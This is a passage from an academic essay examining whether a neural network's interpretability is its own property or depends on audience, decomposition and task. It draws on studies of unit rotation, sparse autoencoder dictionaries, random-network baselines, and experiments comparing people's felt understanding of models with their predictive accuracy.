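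Their dispute with Páez has more practical consequences. Erasmus and colleagues hold that people cannot understand what they cannot explain. Páez replies in effect that a moving model of the solar system can help someone understand why planets sometimes appear to go backwards, even if they cannot explain it in words. If he is right, a test that asks people to describe a feature will miss some of what they understand, and researchers should also test what people can do with that understanding.

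### Fixing the audience by convention

When people call a substance soluble without naming a solvent, they usually mean soluble in water. Researchers could adopt a similar convention for interpretability by agreeing on a default audience and purpose. They might define it as the proportion of a network's errors that engineers with two years' experience can trace to a cause in one hour with standard tools. Or they might choose a different purpose, such as answering a stated safety question. Each network would then have one score, and a claim that larger networks are less interpretable would have a definite meaning.

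This would preserve part of the scalar view. The score would describe a network relative to a specified audience, much as 36 grams describes salt relative to water. Researchers could use it to rank networks and look for trends, but any conclusion would have to name the audience unless experiments showed that other audiences ranked the networks in the same order. Colin and colleagues report one set of scores for all their participants, so we can't tell from their results whether vision researchers or auditors would rank the six networks the same way.

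If audiences disagreed, the result would depend on which audience was chosen as the standard, just as salt counts as more soluble than iodine when the standard solvent is water. Chemists have good reason to use water, since so much of chemistry and biology happens in it. Neural networks have no equally obvious default audience. A company that chose its own engineers as the standard could report that its networks were becoming more interpretable while refused applicants and outside auditors found them harder to understand.

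Engineers get better tools and learn what to look for, so they may come to understand a network that they couldn't understand a few years earlier. If researchers tested each new network on the engineers of its day, rising scores could mean that the networks had become easier to understand or that the engineers had become better at understanding them. To tell the difference, researchers would have to test old and new networks in the same period, on people with the same training and tools.

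## Does interpretability belong to the network or to the way an analyst divides it?

Even with the audience and the task fixed, researchers make another choice before anyone sees an explanation. Nobody can take in a large network all at once, so researchers divide it into parts, such as units or autoencoder features, score a sample of the parts and average the results. A decomposition is the set of parts into which an analyst divides a network. Under decomposition $D$, the score of network $N$ is

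$$S(N, D) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the score of part $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight in the average, usually the same for every part. If another decomposition of the same network would give a very different $S$, then a difference between two networks may have more to do with how researchers divided them than with the networks.

### One function, two sets of parts

Suppose that a layer with two units has to store two concepts: the amount of wheel in a picture, $x$, and the amount of window, $y$. It stores them as

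$$a_1 = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt 2}$$

A picture with only a wheel ($x=1$, $y=0$) gives activations of 0.71 and 0.71, and a picture with only a window gives 0.71 and −0.71. Anyone who studied the units one at a time would find that each responds to both concepts, and would call them polysemantic.

Now treat the two activations as a point in a plane and rotate the plane by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

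$$b_1 = \frac{a_1-a_2}{\sqrt 2} = y, \qquad b_2 = \frac{a_1+a_2}{\sqrt 2} = x$$

so each stands for exactly one concept. The next layer can carry on as before if its weights rotate too. Say one of its units computes $3x + y$. Its weights on $a_1$ and $a_2$ are then about 2.83 and 1.41, while its weights on $b_1$ and $b_2$ are 1 and 3. For a picture with $x=2$ and $y=1$, both versions give 7. In general, if $R$ is the rotation and $W$ holds the next layer's weights,

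$$W a = (W R^{T})(R a)$$

and the two networks give the same output for every input. Scores for single units would be low for one network and high for the other, although no test of their behaviour could tell them apart.

This argument holds only if activations pass from one layer to the next unaltered. In most networks they are altered, usually by a function such as $\max(0, a)$ that acts on each unit separately and turns negative values into zero. With mixed storage, the picture with only a window then gives 0.71 and 0. A picture with half as much of both concepts ($x=y=0.5$) also gives 0.71 and 0, so the next layer receives the same input for both. With separate storage, $x$ and $y$ are never negative, so the function leaves them unchanged. The two networks therefore compute different functions. Reordering the units, or multiplying one by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights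 by the same number, still preserves what the network computes, but a rotation generally doesn't.

So elementwise functions give an analyst only a limited reason to start from the units. The analyst can still rotate the activations after the function has acted and rotate them back before the next layer, which describes the same network in other coordinates. Transformers, the design behind current language models, leave more freedom. Each layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its output to it. No elementwise function acts on the stream's coordinates. With some adjustment for normalisation steps, one could therefore rotate the whole stream, along with every weight that reads from it or writes to it, without changing any output.

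### What rotation does to a measured score

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tried this on a real image network. They used pictures in which people had labelled nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours to whole objects. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared these with the places that carried a given label:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}$$

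A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio, taken over all the pictures, exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. The layer's score was the number of different concepts it had detectors for.

Bau and colleagues then randomly rotated the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The number of concepts fell by 80%, and partial rotations produced smaller drops. A matching counter-rotation in the next layer would keep every output the same. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the full rotation on two more AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects, and the score dropped significantly in both.

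The experiment is good evidence against the suggestion in some earlier work that random combinations of units are as interpretable as the units, and it suggests that training lines some concepts up with the unit axes. A defender of the scalar view could therefore say that the units are the network's natural parts. But comparing units with a random rotation only shows that they are more interpretable than a typical set of directions. In the example with wheels and windows, most rotations would also leave the concepts mixed, and an analyst would have to look for the one that separates them.

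Two studies found directions that were more interpretable than single neurons. *Local vs distributed representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared single neurons with learned dictionaries of directions in experiments with people, and concluded that the dictionaries are the better basis for interpretability. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used a computer simulation in place of human judges. Directions found by clustering the activations scored significantly higher than single neurons, even in recordings from the brain's visual cortex.

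Rankings based on units may be unsound, because some networks may gain more than others from a better decomposition. Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Its accuracy was 50.5%, against 50.0% for the standard version, but it had significantly fewer concept detectors. They attribute this to the rescaling, which they say makes it easy for training to rotate the axes. If they are right, many of the missing concepts may still be in the network, along directions that the method never examined.

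The other reason is that the choice of units can affect comparisons between networks. In their 2026 study of six image networks, Colin and colleagues explain that superposition affects some networks more than others, so scoring neurons can hide differences that a dictionary would reveal. They also describe an automated study that traced most of the differences between networks to a tail of very uninterpretable units, which it linked to superposition. Those units would be the most likely to split into clearer parts under another decomposition.

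Bau and colleagues ranked ResNet above VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet using a score they called comparable across networks. The score applies the same rule to each network, but it counts concepts that line up with units, and that count can also rise with the number of units. When they removed AlexNet's later layers and tripled the width of the last convolutional layer to 768 units, many more concepts lined up with its units, while accuracy stayed about the same. The ranking is evidence about alignment with units, and it would have to be tested with other ways of dividing the networks before it could support a claim about the networks in general.

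### No settled list of features

This would matter less if each network had one correct list of features, because researchers could agree to score those features. Sparse autoencoders, which approximate activations as sums of a few features, once seemed likely to find such a list. The researcher chooses the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, which is the full set of features it learns.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether the features approach a canonical list as the dictionary grows. They call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of features that don't split into simpler ones. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and used two existing autoencoders for a larger language model, Gemma 2 2B.

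To test completeness, they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. The approximation improved if a feature supplied something the smaller dictionary lacked, and got worse if the two dictionaries already overlapped there. Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". So the smallest dictionary missed some things entirely and described others more coarsely.

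They then tested whether features in a large dictionary could be broken into simpler ones, by training another autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions. It described each direction with about four of 2,304 more basic ones. For example, it split a feature for Albert Einstein into directions for science, fame, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of the basic directions picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the basic directions accounted for only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so they may not capture everything in the Einstein feature.

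Neither dictionary is obviously wrong about Einstein. A part of the network that recalls his birthplace would need to identify him, while a part that predicts scientific vocabulary might only need to detect that the text is about a scientist. Describing these computations in terms of individual people would make the first look simple and the second complicated, because the description of the second would have to list every scientist. Describing them in terms of attributes would do the reverse.

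Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to illustrate how the training penalty, which keeps most features inactive, affects the choice of dictionary. Three colours and three shapes can give a dictionary of six features, two of which are active for a blue square, or a dictionary of nine, with one feature for each combination. If, for example, colour and shape directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, the smaller dictionary describes a blue square with two strengths of 1, totalling 2, while the larger one uses a single strength of $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. Both descriptions are exact, but a penalty on the total strength favours the larger dictionary. A person who wants to know where the network represents "blue" would prefer the smaller one, because it has one feature for blue instead of three.

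Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and recommend trying several sizes on the task at hand. They studied only two language models. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist, but their evidence suggests that autoencoders have not found them. Barez and colleagues list a related problem, instability across random starts, among the failure modes of autoencoders.

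*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposes criteria for a good dictionary. Its features should correspond one-to-one with concepts, cover every concept and all be used, with only a few active on any input. These criteria are helpful once we have a list of concepts, but the result depends on which list we use. If the concepts are three colours and three shapes, the six-feature dictionary meets the criteria and the nine-feature dictionary doesn't, because a feature such as "blue square" mixes two concepts. If the concepts are the nine coloured shapes, the result is reversed. Zhang and Wang accept that their test for single concepts applies to a concept set fixed at a stated level of detail, which someone has to choose.

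They also question the equal weights in the average. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i(h)$ on an activation vector $h$, it accounts for a share

$$\rho_i(h) = \frac{|f_i(h)|}{\sum_j |f_j(h)|}$$

of the total strength on an input, and these shares are very uneven. Across their autoencoders, which have thousands of features each, the ten most frequently active features supply a median of 7.8% of the total, and over 30% in some cases. Zhang and Wang find that the features with the largest shares are systematically less interpretable and more redundant. To see what this can do to an average, take 1,000 features, of which ten score 0.2 and supply 30% of the strength, while the rest score 0.8. The ordinary mean is 0.79, but the mean weighted by strength is 0.62. Neither the network nor the dictionary has changed.

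### Two exact accounts of the same computation

One might hope that experiments on a network would eventually show which decomposition is right. They can rule out many candidates, but some disagreements survive any experiment. Take an invented network with two inputs, $A$ and $B$, that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, A+B), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, A+B-1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

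| Inputs equal to 1 | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An analyst who studies the units will say that $h_1$ counts the inputs that are 1, $h_2$ detects when both are 1, and the network computes $h_1 - 2h_2$. Another analyst, who studies directions, will say that $h_1 - h_2$ detects whether at least one input is 1, and that the network computes "at least one" minus "both".

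Both accounts are correct for every input. Researchers often try to settle such questions by changing activations and watching the output, but here both accounts predict the same result for any change to $h_1$ and $h_2$, because $h_1 - 2h_2$ and $(h_1 - h_2) - h_2$ are the same expression. Statisticians call an explanation non-identifiable when even unlimited evidence would not single it out. The first analyst can say that the network has a unit for counting and none for "at least one". The second can reply that a logician would find the second account easier to follow, but that makes interpretability depend on the audience again.

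Anyone can translate between the two accounts in this example in one line, but in a large network the translation may be so long that a person who understands one account would not recognise the other.

### Single weights as parts

Analysts can also divide a network into individual weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many weights have a short description of when they matter. They compared two dense language models with two sparse ones, in which training had forced about 98% or 99% of the weights to zero.

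For each sampled weight, the researchers set the weight to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model used those places to write up to 100 short programs to pick out where the weight matters. To test a program, the researchers switched the weight off everywhere, then restored it only in the places the program selected, and measured how much of the damage disappeared. They also tried restoring it only in all the other places. If restoring the weight in the selected places removes 90% of the damage and restoring it elsewhere removes 20%, the score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best program scores at least 0.75 and selects no more than half of the text.

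| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The strictest column is the most informative, because a search through 100 programs will sometimes find one that fits a text by accident. The models ranked in the same order under each of four language models, and at every threshold and number of programs tested. The percentages were less stable, changing by up to about 30 points depending on the language model.

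This ranking is robust, and comparing the two story models is especially useful because they share an architecture. But it ranks models by how understandable their single weights are. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that single weights are not an interpretable basis for dense models, and they hope to apply the method to dense models once researchers find a better basis. Pythia-70m could score 0.4% on single weights and much higher on some other set of parts.

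The percentages also leave out weights that are exactly zero. If we count those as understood, since they do nothing, the sparse code model goes from 15% to over 99% with no change to its weights. A network whose weights were all zero would score 100%.

Changing the size of the parts can change what they seem to do. One unit in the code model responds to numbers, and "detects digits" would be a fair description of it. Most of its nine incoming weights have narrower roles, such as responding to one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers.

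### High scores without any learning

The choice of decomposition can also produce high scores for networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and judged whether marked tokens fit the descriptions, a test called fuzzing.

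In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and earlier work on a one-layer model had found that such scores separate trained from random networks well. The title is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence, but the scores failed to separate the two in the larger models, which are closer to the ones people most want to understand.

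Random networks can score well because the text they process already has structure. The network starts from the same vector each time the word "the" appears. Random weights scramble that vector in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can learn a direction for it. "Responds to the word 'the'" is then a correct and very clear description of that direction. In a control condition, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, and scores fell to near chance. So the high scores probably didn't come from a shortcut in the test, such as the position of the marked token, because the same shortcut could have raised scores in the control.

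Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose from earlier to later layers, as one would expect if later features stand for more abstract things. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The usual score did not show this difference because a feature scores well whenever its description fits, however trivial the feature.

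Heap and colleagues also found that scores rose with model size in the random networks as well as the trained ones. They suspect that this is because larger models got larger dictionaries, whose features can be more specific and easier to recognise. Scores on this test could therefore rise with model size even if training had contributed nothing.

### The best score over all decompositions

A defender of the scalar view has a natural reply to all of this. A bad choice of parts can make any network look confusing, just as a bad map can make a simple town look confusing. So we should define a network's interpretability as the highest score that any permitted decomposition achieves:

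$$I(N) = \max_{D \in \mathcal{D}} S(N, D)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of permitted decompositions. The two networks that stored wheels and windows differently now get the same value, provided that $\mathcal{D}$ includes rotations. No analyst's choice of a particular $D$ appears in the result, so $I(N)$ is a property of the network again.

It is a property relative to $\mathcal{D}$, though, and rankings can depend on that. Consider two invented networks:

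| Permitted decompositions | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Units only | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Units and all rotations of them | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Allowing more decompositions can never lower a network's value, but here it puts Q ahead of P. The AlexNet with batch normalisation might be a real example of a network like Q, if its concepts are merely rotated. Designers who build named concept modules into a network in effect recommend a decomposition, and such a network would compare best with others if $\mathcal{D}$ contained little besides that decomposition.

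We have to choose which decompositions to allow. If we allowed all of them, an analyst could use one with a part for each picture in the test, active on that picture alone. Every part would be easy to describe, and every network would get a perfect score. Testing on new pictures would rule this out, but we would also have to require that the parts account for most of what the network does. Otherwise an analyst could keep three clear features and discard the rest. We would need to limit the number of parts too, because the account could be too long for anyone to use. Each restriction needs a threshold, and the right limit on the number of parts depends on how much detail a particular reader can handle.

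The maximum is also hard to find. Researchers know only the best score found so far, which, apart from measurement error, is a lower bound on $I(N)$. If the best scores so far are 0.6 for one network and 0.5 for another, a longer search on the second could reverse the order. Better tools would raise the scores of old networks without changing their weights. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also tends to overestimate the maximum. If 100 decompositions all have a true score of 0.5 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the best one will appear to score about 0.63. The drop from 12.0% to 5.0% for Pythia-70m on new text shows why the best-scoring decomposition needs to be retested on new data.

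Researchers can make the definition practical by also fixing the search. $I(N)$ is then the score that a stated procedure reaches with a stated amount of computing, checked on new data. This score is reproducible and could be used to rank networks. But larger networks may need more searching, so giving every network the same amount of computing could make the larger ones look less interpretable. Increasing the amount with network size could hide a real increase in difficulty. Researchers reporting a trend would have to state which policy they used.

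Random networks create a different problem, which a better search won't remove. If a network that has learned nothing gets a high $I(N)$, the score may accurately measure how easy its parts are to describe. But people who ask about interpretability want to know whether they can understand what a network has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend always reporting scores for randomised versions of a network as a baseline. Subtracting that baseline, as one subtracts the effect of guessing, may seem enough.

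Subtracting a random network's score from a trained network's can also mislead. Suppose every feature of a random network responds to a single word and scores 0.9. After training, half the features still do, while the other half represent abstract ideas and score 0.6. The trained network averages 0.75, which is 0.15 below its baseline, even though it has gained features that are worth understanding and that people can partly understand. The baseline also depends on how researchers randomise the network. Heap and colleagues got results closer to those of the trained networks when they drew random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones than when they used the weights from the start of training.

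## Does feeling that one understands a network show that one does?

Once an analyst has divided a network and explained its parts, researchers have two ways to find out whether people understand it. They can measure felt understanding by asking people to rate how well they understand the network, usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Or they can measure predictive success by asking people to predict what the network will do on new inputs. To measure how much an explanation helps, researchers usually take the rate of correct predictions with the explanation and subtract the rate without it, as in the formula given earlier.

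A rating takes a few seconds to collect, while a prediction test needs new cases, a control group and much more of people's time. If ratings and prediction tests ranked networks in the same order, researchers could skip the tests.

### The feeling and the skill

Psychological research gives reason to doubt that people's ratings of their own understanding are a good measure of it. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, cylinder locks and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how a few of the devices work, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts (such as the capitals of countries), procedures and film plots, so it isn't just general overconfidence. It was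 stronger for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones, perhaps because people mistake seeing the parts for knowing how they work together. Pictures of a network's features could likewise lead people to overestimate how well they understand the network.

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in the same year, in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, that the feeling of understanding is poor evidence that an explanation is correct, since ordinary biases such as hindsight bias can produce it. For example, someone who learns that a network classified a photograph as a wolf can usually find something in the picture that makes the answer look inevitable, whether or not the network used it.

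Henk de Regt, another philosopher, defends understanding as a proper aim of science without relying on the feeling of understanding. On his account, a theory is intelligible to scientists who have the skill to use it. One sign of that skill is that they can recognise the theory's qualitative consequences without an exact calculation. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see at once that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

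This kind of intelligibility depends on the person as well as the theory, which fits the relational view, but we can still test for it. It also differs from being able to calculate. In an experiment by Slack and colleagues, people could run a very small neural network by hand more often than they could say how a small change to the input would affect the output.

### Ratings and predictions in the same experiment

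In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) compared people's ratings of explanations with how well those people predicted a network's output. Their experiment became a model for later ones. It had four controls. People made predictions on cases other than those explained, because an explanation often gives away the output for its own case. They predicted before and after seeing explanations. The network was wrong on half of the cases, so people couldn't do well just by giving the true answer. People also had to answer every question, so explanations that covered only a few cases had no advantage.

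Thirty-two students with some training in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions about the outputs of two networks. One network judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students did forward simulation and a variant of counterfactual simulation, in which they saw an input and the network's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of the input. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the network's output.

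Hase and Bansal tested four methods and a combination of them. LIME lists a few parts of the input and gives each a weight. Anchor gives a condition under which the output almost never changes. The prototype method shows a similar known case, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that would reverse the output. The gains below are in percentage points, each with a margin of error of roughly 9 to 13.

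| Explanation | Rating (reviews) | Gain (reviews) | Rating (income) | Gain (income) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | 1.0 | 5.36 | 11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | 1.7 | 4.99 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | 3.7 | 4.20 | 1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | 5.3 |
| Combination | 4.47 | 3.8 | 5.10 | 0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data is statistically distinguishable from zero. LIME also got the highest rating for reviews, where its gain was about one point. The combination came second in the ratings on both datasets but hardly helped people predict the income network's outputs.

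The evidence leaves room for a fairly strong relationship between an explanation's ratings and how helpful it is, although Hase and Bansal conclude that ratings do not appear to predict helpfulness.

Across the five rows of the table, ratings and gains correlate at about 0.5 on both datasets, but five methods are far too few to distinguish this from no correlation. For single predictions about reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A true difference of five points per step would make ratings quite useful. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that they have not shown that there is no association, so their experiment doesn't show that ratings are worthless, but it gives no support for replacing predictions with ratings.

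One example from the study shows how an explanation can seem clear and still not help. The network classified a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, and Anchor's whole explanation was that one word. People then had to predict whether the output would change when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", which meant the explanation no longer applied. Only 7 of 13 answers were right, and no explanation method improved on people's earlier predictions.

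In the nutrition experiments of Buçinca and colleagues, people rated how far they agreed that they understood the AI's recommendation as they decided how fatty each meal was. Those who saw explanations averaged 3.84 out of 5, and those who saw none averaged 3.67, so people evidently felt that they understood a recommendation fairly well even without an explanation. Their ratings of understanding also did not differ significantly between the two styles of explanation, although they caught many more of the AI's errors with example photographs than with ingredient lists. They trusted the AI more with the lists (3.68 against 3.44). Accuracy and felt understanding were both higher with explanations than without, so the ratings did match performance on that broader comparison.

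Misleading explanations can also produce trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when given misleading explanations than when given truthful ones that revealed the bias.

### A visible mechanism can distract from a mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested, in four experiments with 3,800 people, whether people are better at noticing a model's mistakes when they can see exactly how it works. The models were linear formulas that predicted the prices of New York apartments, not neural networks, but the design solves a problem that also affects research on networks. Every participant saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices. The only differences were whether the model used two facts about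 an apartment or eight, and whether participants could see its coefficients.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of them in a control group without a model. For each of 12 apartments, the others guessed what price a model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were odd, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

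People were best at guessing the predictions of the two-fact model with visible coefficients. But they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than those of the eight-fact model with hidden coefficients. Following them would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were. On the two odd apartments, people who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct the model's mistake.

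A person can predict a model's output exactly and still not notice that it is absurd. Suppose a model prices apartments by adding $300,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. For a one-bedroom apartment of 700 square feet with three bathrooms, it predicts $1.6 million. Anyone who can see the formula can calculate this exactly. But to notice that the price is absurd, they have to think about apartments, and the arithmetic may distract them from that.

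Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the visible details overloaded people, who then overlooked the strange combination of rooms. The later experiments support this explanation. When people estimated a price before they saw the model, those with visible coefficients got better at correcting its mistakes. When the researchers highlighted the odd apartments, the disadvantage of visible coefficients essentially disappeared.

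These experiments show that changing how a model is presented can make people better at predicting what it will do but worse at catching its errors. Researchers who measure performance instead of ratings therefore still have to specify which task they are measuring. Because the experiments compare presentations of a model, they don't show that one network is more interpretable than another.

### Confidence in recent experiments

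In the six-network study by Colin and colleagues, people rated their confidence from 1 to 5 whenever they described a feature in words. The table lists those ratings for each network, along with the network's rank on the study's three measures of performance.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |
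| Rank by confidence | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Rank by localizability | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Rank by plausibility | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Rank by agreement | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

DINOv2 drew the highest confidence but came last on two of the three measures and second to last on the third. Colin and colleagues conclude that a network can feel more interpretable than it is. They add that other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations.

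DINOv2 accounts for nearly all of the mismatch between confidence and localizability. The rank correlation between the two is only 0.09 across all six networks, but it rises to 0.9 when DINOv2 is left out. This is weak evidence, because the five remaining networks were chosen after the results were known and the confidence ratings span just 0.3 points. Still, the pattern suggests that confidence may often be a fair guide and occasionally a very bad one. That makes it hard to rely on for a new network, because no one could have told from the ratings alone that DINOv2 was the exception.

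A second 2026 study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues), measured feelings and performance in people who review cases for risk, such as possible fraud. It compared eight versions of Shapley values, a popular kind of explanation that divides a model's score among its inputs. Suppose a fraud model gives a score of 10 with no information about a payment, 40 when given only the amount, 20 when given only the country, and 70 when given both. The amount adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 40. The country adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The two values add up to 60, the whole rise from 10 to 70. The eight versions differ in what they put in place of a missing input, such as a zero, the average or values from past cases.

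Thirty-seven people, including five professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews. They decided whether each case was risky, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. Some reviews had no explanation. The table gives odds ratios for four of the versions of the explanation. The odds ratios for accuracy and confidence compare reviews with and without an explanation, while those for clarity compare each version with the average explanation.

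| Replacement for unknown inputs | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Values from past cases, each input drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from past cases similar to this one | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the model's output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |

An odds ratio of 1.58 means that if half of the reviewers would report strong confidence without an explanation, about 61% would with one. Three of the eight versions substantially raised confidence, including the last two in the table. None reliably raised accuracy or saved time on the slowest cases. Most of the reviewers were familiar with the technique, since 25 of the 37 already knew Shapley values.

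The two ratings also differed. The version that people found clearest was not among those that most raised their confidence. So "felt understanding" may cover several feelings, and a questionnaire would have to specify which one it measures.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on a machine. That is plausible, but higher confidence with unchanged accuracy doesn't establish it. They would have to show that explanations made people accept more of the model's wrong scores. The accuracy results are also imprecise. For the version with an odds ratio of 0.99, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.4, so if people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they could be right anywhere from 73% to 85% of the time with one. People's confidence was somewhat informative, because they were less confident when the model was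 uncertain or its score was far from the truth.

The study didn't test neural networks; its models were logistic regressions and collections of decision trees. It also measured whether people judged the cases correctly rather than whether they could predict the model. It shows that an explanation can raise people's confidence without detectably improving their decisions, but they might still have learned something about the model that these decisions didn't require.

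People's sense that they understand a network can also improve less than their performance. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, the explanations that raised people's scores did not lead to significantly better survey answers.

### Predicting without understanding

Predicting a network's outputs correctly doesn't prove that one understands it either. People can do this without knowing how the network works, most easily by doing its task themselves, as in the earlier example of the image classifier. Hase and Bansal's choice of test cases makes this harder, but a person and a network can still make the same mistakes, such as misclassifying a sarcastic review.

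*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be, using language models in place of human participants. The language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers that were wrong on half of the test cases. Given only a task description and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifiers' behaviour, they scored above 70% on several datasets. Correct cases can contribute at most 50 points to that score, so at least 20 must come from the errors. The language models therefore matched at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes.

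People may do much the same. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants averaged 69.7% before they saw any explanations, so by the same arithmetic they predicted at least 39% of the networks' errors. They could have learned some of this from the 16 examples of each network's outputs they had studied, but explanations can't have contributed.

Subtracting the score without explanations removes this head start, but it doesn't ensure that people use the explanations. Poché and colleagues compared two explanations of how a classifier recognises a dentist from a short biography. One listed terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", and the other listed terms such as "Ph.D." and "professor" as evidence against the class. The methods that produced them each averaged 0.712 for that group of professions. Explanations made the clearest difference on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger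 and annoyance, where the language models could rely less on knowing the task.

Hiding the class names creates another shortcut. When Poché and colleagues replaced "surgeon" with a label such as "Class 0", the best-scoring explanation only linked each label to its class name. This lets the language model do the task itself again, but gives no information about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including this explanation as a baseline and testing on more of the classifier's errors. Both recommendations would also make sense for human participants, who can succeed by elimination in a multiple-choice test like the one Colin and colleagues avoided.

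People can also score well on average but fail on unusual inputs. In the simplified nutrition task, they scored 64% overall but only about 40% on the plates where the AI made a mistake. They could see the true fat content of each plate, so anyone who ignored the explanations and assumed that the AI was always right would have scored 75%. The task had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped people predict the AI.

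The invented credit network from earlier shows why the choice of test cases matters. For applicants who live outside one district, its score depends only on debt and income. Suppose 95 of the 100 applicants in a test live outside that district. Someone who knows only the rule for those applicants will predict at least 95 decisions correctly and may feel sure that they understand the network, yet know nothing about the part that might discriminate. If half of the applicants came from the district, the test would be much more likely to reveal this gap.

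People may be able to predict a network's outputs perfectly without knowing how it computes them. The two ways of working out sums with brackets described earlier, for example, always give the same final answer. To test whether people know which one a network uses, researchers would have to ask them to predict an activation partway through, or the output after someone deletes a unit. In the credit network, they could ask what happens to the refused applicant's score of 16 if an engineer deletes the unit that responds to the district. Someone who understands that unit will say that the score falls to 8, which can't be worked out from the original score alone.

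Some researchers add speed to the test. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, measure intuitive understanding by how much information people's answers carry about a model's outputs per second:

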